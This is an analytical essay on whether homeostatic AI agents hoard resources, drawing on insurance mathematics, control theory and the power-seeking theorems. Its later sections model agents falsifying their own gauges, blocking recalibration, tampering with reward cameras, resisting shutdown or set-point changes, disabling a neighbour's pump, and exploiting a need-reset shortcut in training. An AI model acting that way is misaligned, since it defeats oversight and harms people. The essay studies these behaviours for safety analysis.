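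An agent that discounts the future and has other uses for its resources will hold a limited reserve. Bruno de Finetti posed this problem in 1957 for an insurer trying to pay its owners as much as possible before ruin, counting later payments for less. Loeffen (2008), in *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem*, proves that for a wide range of risks, including some heavy-tailed ones, the best policy is to hold reserves up to a fixed, finite level and pay out everything above it. With a surplus of 0.05 and σ = 1, that level is about 5 units at a discount rate of 1% a step, 29 at 0.1% and 76 at 0.01%. The insurer accepts eventual ruin because complete safety would mean never paying its owners.

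A single reserve level is not always best. Miao (2026), in *When are dividend barriers optimal?*, finds cases in which an insurer with a small surplus should pay all of it out at once, while one with a larger surplus should keep some back. The insurer with the small surplus is too unlikely to survive for saving to be worthwhile. If an agent's reserves work the same way, seeing it spend everything when it has little won't show how much it would keep if it had more. The car-painting AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe doesn't face this trade-off, because it has no other use for its resources.

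Something can also last a very long time without all the resources in the universe. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that, given human-level AI, an institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and enabled it to defend itself against external threats. This still requires dominance on Earth.

### A rival who responds

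Unlike the weather, a rival might respond to how much fuel an agent has left. The earlier conclusions can still hold if the rival's strength is limited. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) calculates safe regions by treating the disturbance as an adversary that always tries to push the system out of bounds. An agent that starts inside one of these regions can stay in bounds for a set period, whatever an opponent within the assumed strength limit does. For protection without a time limit, the agent needs a robust controlled invariant set, described earlier, which also allows for the worst the opponent can do.

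But the opponent may have an advantage. Trodden and colleagues consider an attacker who injects false signals into a control system. If gaps grow by 10% a step and the defender can correct by 5 units, the attacker needs a strength of only slightly more than 4.5 to make lasting defence impossible.

Accumulation can grow without limit when the rival's strength depends on the agent's. Suppose the rival starts with 10 units of strength and adds b units for every unit the agent adds. To match the rival, the agent needs 10/(1 − b) units, which is 20 at b = 0.5 and 100 at b = 0.9. At b = 1, no amount is enough. If the agent needs 1.1 times the rival's strength, as in the example with growing gaps, it needs about 24 units at b = 0.5 and 1,100 at b = 0.9, and it can't reach that ratio once b exceeds about 0.91. Both sides could have satiable goals and still use everything within reach.

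The outcome then depends on whether the agent foresees the response. If b is above 1, each unit the agent adds leaves it further behind. It will keep building if it sees the growing threat as unrelated to its own actions. An agent that understands that its own building causes the threat to grow does better not to build, unless it can prevent the rival from responding.

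## Uncertainty about the agent's own state

The reserve calculations so far assume that the agent knows exactly what it has. But the weather machine reads its charge from a gauge that can be wrong, so it acts on an estimate. The difference between the estimate and the true charge is the estimation error. Uncertainty about its own state can give an agent a reason to hold more charge, buy better instruments or keep checking a result. In one well-studied case, however, the agent should act exactly as if it were certain.

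### When the estimate can stand in for the truth

With a squared penalty and errors that average zero, certainty equivalence applies to uncertainty about the present as well as the future. If the machine estimates its charge at 44, it should add 6 units whether its estimates are typically off by 1 unit or by 10. The variance of the error increases the expected penalty by an amount that the machine's choice cannot change.

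The result also holds for long plans in which effort is penalized. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) reviews the standard version, which has linear dynamics, Gaussian (normally distributed) noise, and squared penalties for deviation and effort. The agent estimates its state with a Kalman filter, which weighs each new reading against a prediction. It then applies the same rule to the estimate as it would to the true state. Engineers call this the separation principle because they can design the estimator and the controller separately.

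The proof splits the expected cost into two parts. One depends on how far the agent departs from this rule, and the other only on the estimation error. Following the rule is therefore best as long as the agent's actions cannot change the error. Georgiou and Lindquist point out that early treatments often assumed that actions cannot change the error, without proving it. The proof has to rule out that a more complicated control rule could extract more information from the same readings.

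Even here, uncertainty leaves the machine worse off. When its estimate is exactly 50, its expected deviation is 16 if the gauge's typical error is 4 units, but only 1 if the typical error is 1 unit. The machine would give up as much as 15 points a step for the better gauge, even though it would respond to any given estimate in the same way.

A sensor's accuracy can also depend on where the agent is. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives an example in which the sensor's noise has a variance of 1 + x² at position x. Before the reading, the agent's estimate of its position has a variance of 2 wherever it goes. If the agent stays at 0, the reading gives it 0.55 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and reduces that variance to 0.67. If it moves to 2, it gains only 0.17 nats, and the variance falls only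 to 1.43.

Now suppose the set-point is at 2 and the agent can correct its position once it has the reading. Its best first move is to about 1.8, where it accepts a small deviation now to get a better estimate later. The gain is only about 0.03 points, but the separation principle no longer holds, because the agent's uncertainty affects where it moves.

### How a floor turns doubt into stock

Doubt has a much larger effect if the agent must stay above a hard limit. Suppose the machine's radio fails below 50 units of charge, and the machine accepts a 1% chance of this at any given time. If it treated its estimate as the truth, it could aim for exactly 50, and its charge would be too low half the time, however good the gauge. For normally distributed errors, it should instead aim for

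50 + 2.33·s

where s is the standard deviation of the estimation error. With an error of 2, that is 54.7.

| Estimation error (s) | Aim for a 1% chance | Aim for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.3 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 54.7 | 59.5 |
| 0.5 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |

Reducing the error from 2 to 0.5 lets the machine hold 3.5 units less at the same level of safety. Better sensing can therefore replace stock, which gives the agent a reason to acquire information as a resource, like fuel.

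Control engineers routinely use such margins, often in model predictive control (MPC), where a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) explains that the true state can be outside its limits even when the estimated state is within them. Engineers therefore tighten the limits on the estimate. *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (2023) does this so that the true state meets its limits with a chosen probability, as in the radio example. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead draws a tube around the predicted path, wide enough to contain the true one, and requires the whole tube to stay in the safe region. In *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025), the margin must also cover outside disturbances and errors in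 the controller's model.

Even with the floor, the agent can still estimate its state first and act afterwards. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes a broader separation principle, in which the controller receives the whole probability distribution over states instead of a single best guess, because it must account for how wrong that guess might be. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, bound how much an agent can lose by using only the best guess, but their bounds require smooth costs and dynamics, and a radio that suddenly fails at 50 units breaks that smoothness.

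If the gauges' errors are independent, they partly cancel, so n gauges with an error of 2 each have a combined error of 2/√n. Suppose the machine loses 1 point for each unit of charge it holds above the floor. It then wants 8 gauges if each gauge lowers its score by 0.1 points, and about 175 if each lowers it by 0.001. Halving the margin takes four times as many gauges, so the number it wants rises quickly as the penalty per gauge falls.

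Disturbances make gauges less useful. Suppose the weather can also move the charge by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 3, before the machine can respond. The machine must then aim for 58.4 with a gauge error of 2, or 57.0 with a perfect gauge. A perfect gauge therefore lowers the target by 1.4 units of charge, compared with 4.7 in calm weather.

An agent can also get more out of the sensing capacity it already has. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that forage on a six-by-six grid and die if they run out of food or water. Each agent had four internal gauges, one of which carried no useful information. In one version, every gauge was right 65% of the time. In another, the agent raised the accuracy of the gauge for the need it believed was most urgent to 90%, which lowered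 the others to about 57% each. Over 11 layouts, agents with equally accurate gauges survived 20% of their trials, while those that prioritized the most urgent need survived 41%. Agents that instead raised the accuracy of the gauge for their least urgent need did worse than those with equally accurate gauges.

When Grimbly and colleagues raised the total accuracy well above this level, survival fell for both versions. They attribute the fall among agents with equal gauges to planning that committed too firmly to one course of action. An agent that plans imperfectly may therefore gain less from extra sensors than the formulas suggest. The researchers also wrote the rule for directing attention, so the experiment measures the value of selective sensing but does not test whether agents would learn to seek it.

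### Does an agent that is never certain spend without limit?

According to *If Anyone Builds It*, an agent that is never certain of its success would want all available resources. An example is Bostrom's agent that keeps counting its paperclips.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it has made the wrong number of items, and it loses 100 points if it is wrong. Its expected loss is 1 point. Each check removes 90% of the remaining doubt, because it exposes most mistakes, which the agent can then correct.

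| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.009 |

If each check lowers the agent's score by 0.05 points, the agent stops after two. It still has a doubt of one in 10,000, but a third check would be worth less than the 0.05 points it takes away. Even if a mistake lost it 100 million points, the agent would stop after eight checks. If checks don't lower its score, it never stops, although the twentieth is worth only about 10⁻¹⁹ points.

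So permanent doubt leads an agent to put unlimited resources into checking only if it gives up nothing by checking, or if what it gives up keeps shrinking as fast as the value of the checks. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that we should expect a very capable AI with a single goal to meet this condition, because it has no better use for its resources. That is a fair objection to the figure of 0.05, which stands for the value of whatever else the agent could have done.

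But a check can also spoil the result. If each check has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so irreparably, it lowers the agent's score by 0.001 points on average, and the agent stops after three checks even if they use no resources. If the chance is one in 10²⁰, the agent stops after 18 checks. A plan to turn a planet into counting equipment would carry much larger risks than that, including the risk that people resist.

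These small numbers depend on how much each check reduces the agent's doubt. Suppose one check halves the original doubt, two reduce it to a third, three to a quarter, and so on. If each check deducts 0.001 points, the agent now makes 31 checks instead of 3. If each deducts one millionth of a point, it makes 999 instead of 6. The agent still stops eventually for any fixed deduction, but we can't assume that it stops early.

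A check is also worthless if the agent cannot act on the result. The agent in the example loses points for having the wrong number of paperclips, not for being unsure of the number. If its designer scores the number at noon, it gains nothing by recounting at one o'clock. A deadline therefore ends the motive to check, unless the agent can gain by changing the score afterwards.

A homeostatic agent usually has no final deadline, and its doubt returns as its state changes. If the weather machine faced the same 1% doubt every hour, it would make two checks an hour. At 0.05 points per check, it would lose 0.1 points an hour, or 876 points a year. The total loss would grow without limit, but the hourly rate would stay the same.

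### Doubt that more checking cannot remove

Repeated checks with the same instrument can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose 0.9 percentage points of the agent's doubt come from the chance of an ordinary miscount, and the other 0.1 points from the chance that its camera is faulty and would give the same wrong number every time. Recounting with that camera reduces only the doubt about a miscount. Two recounts are still worth making at 0.05 points each, but no number of recounts brings the total doubt below 0.1%.

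A second camera of a different design would be worth 0.09 points if it removed 90% of the doubt about the first. The agent could therefore gain more from an independent instrument than from a hundred more looks through the old one. The same applies to the weather machine's gauges. If they all share an error with a standard deviation of 1, perhaps because they use the same wiring, adding more gauges can't bring the safety margin below 2.3 units.

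Some of an agent's uncertainty about its own state may remain no matter what it measures. For example, an agent might wonder whether all its memories are false, but the result of any check would become another memory it could doubt. If no available action reduces this doubt, the agent gains nothing by using resources on it. An agent may therefore use fewer resources when its uncertainty is permanent than when it can keep reducing it.

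An agent that stops only at a fixed level of confidence has the same weakness as the earlier agent with a risk threshold. If its doubt must fall to 0.05% before it stops, but the faulty camera keeps that doubt above 0.1%, it will recount forever.

Something similar may happen in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). According to *Induction of compulsive-like washing by blocking the feeling of knowing*, nobody can be logically certain that no threat exists, so people normally stop taking precautions when they get an internal feeling of having done enough. The theory is that this feeling is missing or too weak in OCD.

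Hinds, Woody and colleagues (2012), in *When Too Much Is Not Enough*, tested whether the problem in compulsive washing lies in how the alarm response starts or how it stops. Patients with washing compulsions and healthy volunteers put a hand into a bin of diapers, then washed for 30 seconds. Judging by a heart-rate measure, both groups were about equally alarmed at first, but the wash calmed the patients much less. Patients with checking compulsions calmed down about as well as the volunteers. The parallel with machines is loose, but it suggests that an agent's first response to a threat may be quite normal and still be a poor guide to when it will stop responding.

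How much information people seek also seems to depend on what they must give up to get it. The review *Active information sampling in health and disease* reports that patients with higher compulsivity scores tend to seek more information, particularly when they have to give up little for it. In *Excessive Checking in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, patients had to decide whether two similar images were the same, and never learned the answer. They checked excessively, and those with less confidence checked more.

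### Protecting sensors and falsifying them

An agent scored on its true charge has a reason to protect its gauge. If the gauge broke and the estimation error rose from 2 to 10, the agent would have to aim for 73.3 units of charge instead of 54.7, which is 18.6 units more. Falsifying the gauge would gain the agent nothing and leave it as badly informed as if the gauge had broken.

If the designer scores the gauge reading instead, the machine can improve its score by falsifying the reading. At a true charge of 30, forcing the gauge to show 50 removes a deviation of 400 without adding any charge. Metoyer's trained agents had a similar incentive, since they could neglect their task for a shortcut that reset their needs. If the machine also uses the same gauge to decide when to charge, it still has a reason not to falsify it, because it may run flat without noticing and lose the reading altogether.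 A second, accurate gauge for its own use would remove that reason.

An agent may not know what determines its reward. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes a hypothetical box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows the number to an agent, which receives it as a reward. The agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera sees. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so it learns that it can ignore the box.

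This experiment can settle the question in only one direction, because the rewards always come through the camera. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), the paper behind the article, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an agent may conclude that the reward signal was itself the goal, and that "no observation can refute that". More checking would not lead such an agent back to what its designers meant.

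Falsifying the number would not necessarily make the agent stop acting. The number cannot exceed 1, so at any moment the agent can be as satisfied as a homeostatic agent at its set-point. But the agent also counts future readings, and asteroids, cosmic rays or people might interfere with the camera. The article concludes that the agent would want all usable energy on Earth to guard the camera. This is the case of free protection again, and the conclusion depends on the agent having no other use for the energy and facing no drawback from taking it.

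Both agents guard their sensors, so we can't tell them apart by that alone. They would respond differently to an offer of recalibration. The machine scored on its true charge could keep a smaller safety margin with a more accurate gauge. Recalibration would return the machine that has fixed its reading at 50 to a deviation of 400, so that machine has a reason to keep the engineer away.

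## From holding reserves to controlling surroundings and removing threats

An agent that keeps an engineer away from its gauge protects its score by limiting what somebody else can do, not by building up a stock. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) gave economists terms for this difference. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller when it happens, while self-protection makes it less likely to happen. The weather machine's fuel tank is self-insurance, because storms still cover the panel but the charge falls less far. A stronger shelter is self-protection, and so is disabling the neighbour's pump.

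Stored fuel and shelter each reduce the need for the other. With an empty tank, a one in ten chance of a storm gives the machine an expected deviation of 40, and a shelter that keeps out half the storms reduces that by 20. With 10 units of fuel, the expected deviation is only 10, so the same shelter reduces it by 5. With 20 units, the shelter makes no difference. A machine that no storm can reach doesn't need to store fuel for storms.

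A single reserve can protect against several threats. The same 20 units help against a storm or the pump, as long as the two don't strike together, whereas disabling the pump helps only against the pump. But a reserve doesn't help against anything that disables the agent itself, such as an owner switching off a machine with a full tank. If the machine has a reason to avoid being switched off, it can do so only by protecting itself.

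### Why self-protection affects other people more

A reserve affects other people mainly by leaving less for them. A 20-unit tank harms nobody if fuel is plentiful, but when fuel is scarce, a larger tank does more harm. A machine that protects itself acts on whatever is causing its loss, which may be a person. The neighbour loses the whole pump even if the machine needs very little else, so limiting how much the machine may store does not prevent this kind of harm.

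The machine could cut the pump's wire, fit a lock to its own cable, or buy the neighbour a battery. If all three reduce the risk equally, the objective ranks them only by what the machine gives up. Cutting the wire may well be the easiest, and a penalty on the gap between the charge and 50 gives no weight to the neighbour's supply.

One agent can gain control without another losing it. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with whatever anyone suggested. Each can bring about any outcome, so in a sense each has absolute power. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of others' power. The machine and the neighbour are in that position whenever the line has too little charge for both.

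### When an agent goes from storing to removing

Suppose again that a threat causes a loss of 1 point with a probability of 0.05 in each step, and that the agent can remove it permanently by giving up 3 points once. With a discount factor of γ, the threat's expected total loss is 0.05/(1−γ), which is 5 points at γ = 0.99 and 0.5 at γ = 0.9. The agent with γ = 0.99 therefore removes the threat, while the less patient agent tolerates it. Removal becomes worthwhile once γ exceeds about 0.983, where the expected loss equals 3 points.

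The agent can now also give up 1 point, once, for a tank that reduces each loss from 1 to 0.2. The table adds the points the agent gives up to those it still expects to lose.

| γ | Do nothing | Buy the tank | Remove the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **0.5** | 1.1 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 5 | **2** | 3 |
| 0.999 | 50 | 11 | **3** |

The agent with γ = 0.99 no longer removes the threat, because relying on the tank leaves it with a smaller total loss. The tank raises the discount factor above which removal is best from 0.983 to 0.995. Above 0.995, the small losses that the tank doesn't prevent add up to more than the loss from removing the threat. Easily obtained reserves can therefore keep a moderately patient agent from acting against its neighbours, but not a very patient one.

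This assumes that the threat never comes back. If the neighbour replaces the pump after 20 steps on average, removing it once saves the agent with γ = 0.999 only about 1 point instead of 50, which is less than the 3 points it takes. To gain the other 49, the agent would have to stop the neighbour from replacing the pump. Patience can thus shift the agent's interest from the pump to the person who owns it. (The neighbour may also respond by becoming a bigger threat, which makes removal less attractive to an agent that foresees this.)

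Whether removing a threat is worthwhile also depends on the form of the objective. An agent that earns a reward for each reduction in deviation regains most of the loss from a short shock when it recovers. Removing the threat is worth only 0.05 points to it at any discount factor, so it would never give up 3 points to do so. By contrast, an agent that maximises its average score per step over an endless future would accept any one-off loss to avoid losing 0.05 points a step, because a single loss doesn't change an endless average.

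### What being switched off counts as

Whether a homeostatic agent resists shutdown depends on how its objective treats the time after shutdown. Suppose the agent minimises its discounted deviations, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and expects to lose 5 points if it stays on.

| After shutdown | Loss if switched off | Loss if left on | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deviation still counts, at 1 per step | 100 | 5 | to stay on |
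| No further deviation counts | 0 | 5 | to be off |
| The agent is charged the loss it would have expected | 5 | 5 | neither |

In the first case, the agent would give up as much as 95 points to prevent shutdown. Whether this case applies depends partly on what physically happens when the agent is off. If an agent heats a greenhouse, the greenhouse gets cold. But if the weather machine draws no power when it is off, its battery may stay at 50 units. It would then have no reason to resist shutdown, even if its objective still counts the time after shutdown.

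In the second case, shutdown is the agent's best outcome, because every further step can only add to its losses. It would give up to 5 points to have someone switch it off, which makes it safe in one respect but not very useful to its owner. In the third case, the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing shutdown, but the designer has to work out the right charge.

Whether an agent loses by being switched off depends on its objective. An agent that earns a point for every step inside a band always does, and it loses more if it has protected itself against other threats. If it has a 5% chance per step of leaving the band for good, its expected future reward, discounted at γ = 0.99, is about 17 points. If that chance is 0.1%, the reward is about 91 points.

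If the agent earns rewards for reducing its deviation and the rewards end at shutdown, its incentive to avoid shutdown depends on its current state. At a charge of 30, the weather machine can still earn 400 points by recharging, so it has a strong reason to stay on. At 50 it has nothing left to earn, and shutdown benefits it slightly by preventing future shocks. An owner who tests the off switch only at a charge of 50 could wrongly conclude that the machine has no reason to resist shutdown at lower charges.

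Pihlakas expects an agent in equilibrium to accept a new set-point. That is reasonable if the score uses whatever set-point is current. But if the agent judges the future by its old set-point, a change from 50 to 60 means a squared deviation of 100 in every later step, or a discounted total of 10,000 points at γ = 0.99, so the agent has good reason to prevent the change.

### What the theorems prove about most goals

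The best-known mathematical results on shutdown and power concern large collections of goals, not one known goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study agents that act optimally in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over a range of reward functions, and the factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where it can stay, or from which it can move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, which is the average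 of the larger of two such random numbers.

In these theorems, "most" means most of the variants produced by rearranging one reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. In a simple version of the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 points can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Survival is best in four of them and death in two.

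Some of the theorems hold at every discount factor. If one action gives the agent a matching copy of every path that another action offers, plus other useful paths, then most variants favour the first action, subject to some conditions on which states the agent can reach in other ways. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have such exact symmetry. The strength of the tendency also depends on how patient the agent is. An agent with γ = 0 looks only at the next state, so if rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, it is as likely to move towards a dead end as towards a state with a thousand options.

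For agents that maximise average reward, the conditions are much easier to meet, because only the states where the agent ends up matter. Under most variants, an agent that can settle in at least two other states does best by avoiding any given state it can never leave. Designers often represent shutdown as such a state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid shutdown. They show that an action that increases power under average reward also does so when γ is close enough to 1, but leave open whether it is then usually the best action. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

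Optimal agents also don't necessarily seek power. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is best for only a third of reward functions. This can happen because power depends on the average reward an agent could get, and a few very good possibilities can raise that average without being useful for most goals.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli show that agents can tend to seek power without being optimal, as long as they are "retargetable", meaning that changes to an agent's goal can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. If every goal that leads the agent to a smaller set of outcomes has n distinct variants that lead it to a larger set, then at least n times as many variants favour the larger set as the smaller one.

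This covers satisficers, which choose at random among options that are good enough. With the Pac-Man values and a threshold of 3 points, death is not good enough in two of the six orders, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit are both good enough, so it survives half the time. No order makes death more likely than survival, but the tendency is weaker than for an optimal agent because four of the six orders favor neither.

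A satisficer of this kind may avoid shutdown without trying to. If 99 of 100 acceptable plans involve staying on, it stays on 99% of the time. It may also choose a plan with an enormous tank because that plan is acceptable. The threshold agent in the protection model, by contrast, acquires only enough protection to reach its threshold.

Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to grow as agents become more capable. They give the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with many rooms. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, so changing the reward can't make it choose an outcome in another room. An algorithm that explores better can reach those outcomes, so its choices change when the reward does.

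### One set-point objective is not most objectives

A homeostatic objective is a single reward function, and most of the variants made by swapping its scores among states look nothing like it. In one variant, a charge of 12 units might be perfect, 13 terrible and 90 nearly perfect. An agent acts on its own goal, so we can't predict its behavior from what most variants would favor. Thorstad raises this problem for goals in general. An agent that scores shutdown at 3 and its other possible resting places at 1 or 2 will choose shutdown, even though agents with most variants of its goal would not.

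Counting variants works especially badly for goals that are easy to satisfy. Suppose the weather machine can settle in any of 100 states, one of which is off, and only one state has no penalty. Off is that state in 1% of variants, and in the other 99% the machine does better by staying on. If 40 of the 100 states have no penalty, off is one of them in 40% of variants. The machine then has other states that are just as good, so it has no preference about shutdown. In the other 60% it still does better by staying on, and in no variant does it do better by shutting down. The theorem therefore holds, but it describes an agent much less determined to stay on.

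Thorstad also proposes a test called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is an easy way to make agents safe, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much the same and ignore their number. If it would ignore their number, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state. A homeostatic agent would ignore the number, because a thousand states with zero deviation are no better for it than one.

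Turner and colleagues would accept some of this. They say we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking if we know nothing else about it, but that we do know designers try to choose good ones. They add that choosing well may still be hard. Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs its own argument. A person who helps an old lady across the street could have had values that favoured robbing her, but upbringing and learning make that unlikely, however many crimes are possible.

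For a homeostatic agent, realistic mistakes are more informative than random swaps. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem counts only variants within the allowed range of goals. If the designer can set the target anywhere from 40 to 60 but the score for being off is fixed, all 21 whole-number targets may well lead to the same choice about shutdown. A mistake in the score for being off is more serious. An agent that expects to lose 0.05 per step while on prefers to be off if being off counts as a deviation of 0.04 per step, but prefers to stay on if it counts as 0.06. If the agent reduces its other risks until it expects to lose only 0.001 per step, a penalty of 0.002 per step for being off is enough to make it resist shutdown. Thorstad is right that counting variants is a poor guide, but a small error in a set-point objective can still reverse the agent's preference about shutdown.

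### How a longer horizon leads to contested positions

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, describes simulations of power in small grid worlds in *Summary of the sequence*. The simulations gave each cell a random reward, found the best policy, and repeated this for many sets of rewards to measure how useful each position was on average. In a maze, an agent with γ = 0.01 had roughly equal power at every junction, less in corridors and least in dead ends. At γ = 0.99, power was concentrated in a few cells near the centre, from which the agent could reach everything else quickly.

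The simulations also included two agents, one representing a human and the other a more capable AI. When their goals were unrelated, they tended to compete for useful positions. Together with the effect of the horizon, this suggests that patient agents may come into conflict because they value the same few positions, even if none of them cares what the others ultimately achieve.

The results are averages over random goals, so we can't infer from them which position a particular homeostatic agent would want. The weather machine, for example, needs a route to its own charger rather than a central position on the map. But if several machines with different set-points draw on one power line, controlling that line is useful to all of them, and the more patient each machine is, the more it benefits from lasting control.

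### From keeping options open to disempowering people

In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) takes the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with ours. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that this is far from the catastrophe people worry about. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not how much power agents would want or what harm they would accept to get it.

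Thorstad draws on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that if we assume little about an agent's designers, only a few means are useful for most goals: preserving options, preserving current aims and leaving less to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering people may close options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. The weather machine's neighbour, for example, might repair its panel after a storm. Getting rid of the neighbour would then reduce the risk of interference but increase the risk that a damaged panel goes unrepaired.

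What we know about a homeostatic agent's objective gives us reasons both to expect and to doubt that it will seek control. A squared penalty gives the agent a reason to leave less to chance. But its objective can also include the neighbour. Disabling the pump saves the machine 0.05 points a step. If the objective also deducts 0.06 points for each step that the neighbour goes without power, disabling the pump is a net loss at every discount factor. A single deduction of 10 points would deter the agent with γ = 0.99 but not the one with γ = 0.999.

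### When power can be ranked, and when it becomes tempting

Tarsney doubts that power alone can predict most choices, because most real options involve trade-offs. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can work for all distributions of goals.

In the proof, an agent chooses between two kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. It can either rule out one and leave the rest equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 does better by ruling out the bad one, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 does better by raising the chance of the good one, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11.

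Tarsney distinguishes agents that are "easy to please" from those that are "hard to please". A weather machine that accepts a wide range of charge levels is easy to please, so it mainly wants power to prevent the worst outcomes. A machine that must stay at exactly 50 units in a stormy place is hard to please, so it wants finer control over everything that moves its charge. Neither kind of power is always safer for other people, because preventing an outcome can mean controlling everyone who might cause it.

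The trade-offs largely disappear for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that this would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides. In a world of many comparably strong agents, an agent may never get the chance to gain such power.

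A homeostatic agent's prospects may already be very good. Its deviation can't fall below zero, so complete control can at most remove the loss it still expects. Suppose that a failed attempt to gain control gets the agent switched off, and that being off counts as a deviation of 1 per step. If the agent now expects to lose 0.05 per step, it should make the attempt only if the chance of failure is below 5%. With the tank, which reduces the expected loss to 0.01 per step, the limit is 1%. The discount factor doesn't change these limits, because it affects the present losses and the losses after a failure equally. A maximiser that could raise its score a hundredfold, and would score zero if it failed, should accept any chance of failure below 99%.

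These limits apply only if the agent has something to lose. If a failed attempt had no consequences, even a tiny expected loss would be a reason to try. And a very capable agent might face a risk of failure far below 1%, in which case being nearly satisfied would not be enough to stop it.

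## Testing trained agents for accumulation

The calculations so far describe agents that do as well as possible by their own objectives. Training often produces agents that don't, so a trained agent may gather far more or far fewer resources than would best serve its objective.

A full tank would prove little by itself. The weather machine might have filled it to prepare for storms, but it might also have had no other use for the fuel, or have picked up a habit of filling tanks during training. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to measure:

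- how much the agent stores outside the regulated quantity while that quantity is on target and supply is normal
- how much it gives up for protection, such as a stronger shelter, a spare gauge or the effort of disabling the pump
- how both amounts change with the discount factor, the shock rate and the sensor noise.

The most informative part of the test is varying the agent's patience, the frequency of shocks and the sensor noise. An agent that prepares for shocks should hold less when it is impatient or when shocks are rare. In a world without shocks, it should hold nothing that takes effort to get. Sensor noise helps to tell objectives apart, because a noisier sensor should raise the target of an agent with a hard floor but not that of an agent with only a squared penalty. If the stock stays the same through all these changes, the agent is probably following a habit.

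The experiment must also run until the stock levels off, because an agent that will stop at 20 units looks the same early on as one that will stop at 20,000. Published experiments cover only parts of this test.

### Agents that could reset their own needs

Metoyer, who proved the cap on the return from simulated needs, trained agents in two small grid worlds. In both, the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. It then has to reach a goal in the door task, which allows 640 steps in total, or pick up a ball in the corridor task, which allows 270. The agent earns up to 1 point for succeeding, and less if it is slow.

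The agent also has needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. The deviation is the sum of the squared needs, and the agent earns a reward whenever the deviation falls, up to the cap of 0.75 per episode.

In some runs, the agent could also choose an action that set all its needs to zero. In the table, a run is solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its episodes near the end of training. Normalisation is a common step that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

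| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Door | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Door | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Door | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Corridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, agents with the reset solved the door task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The needs themselves helped. With normalisation on, agents without needs, which learned only from the task reward, solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Adding slow-growing needs raised this to all 20, and adding the reset as well lowered it to 1.

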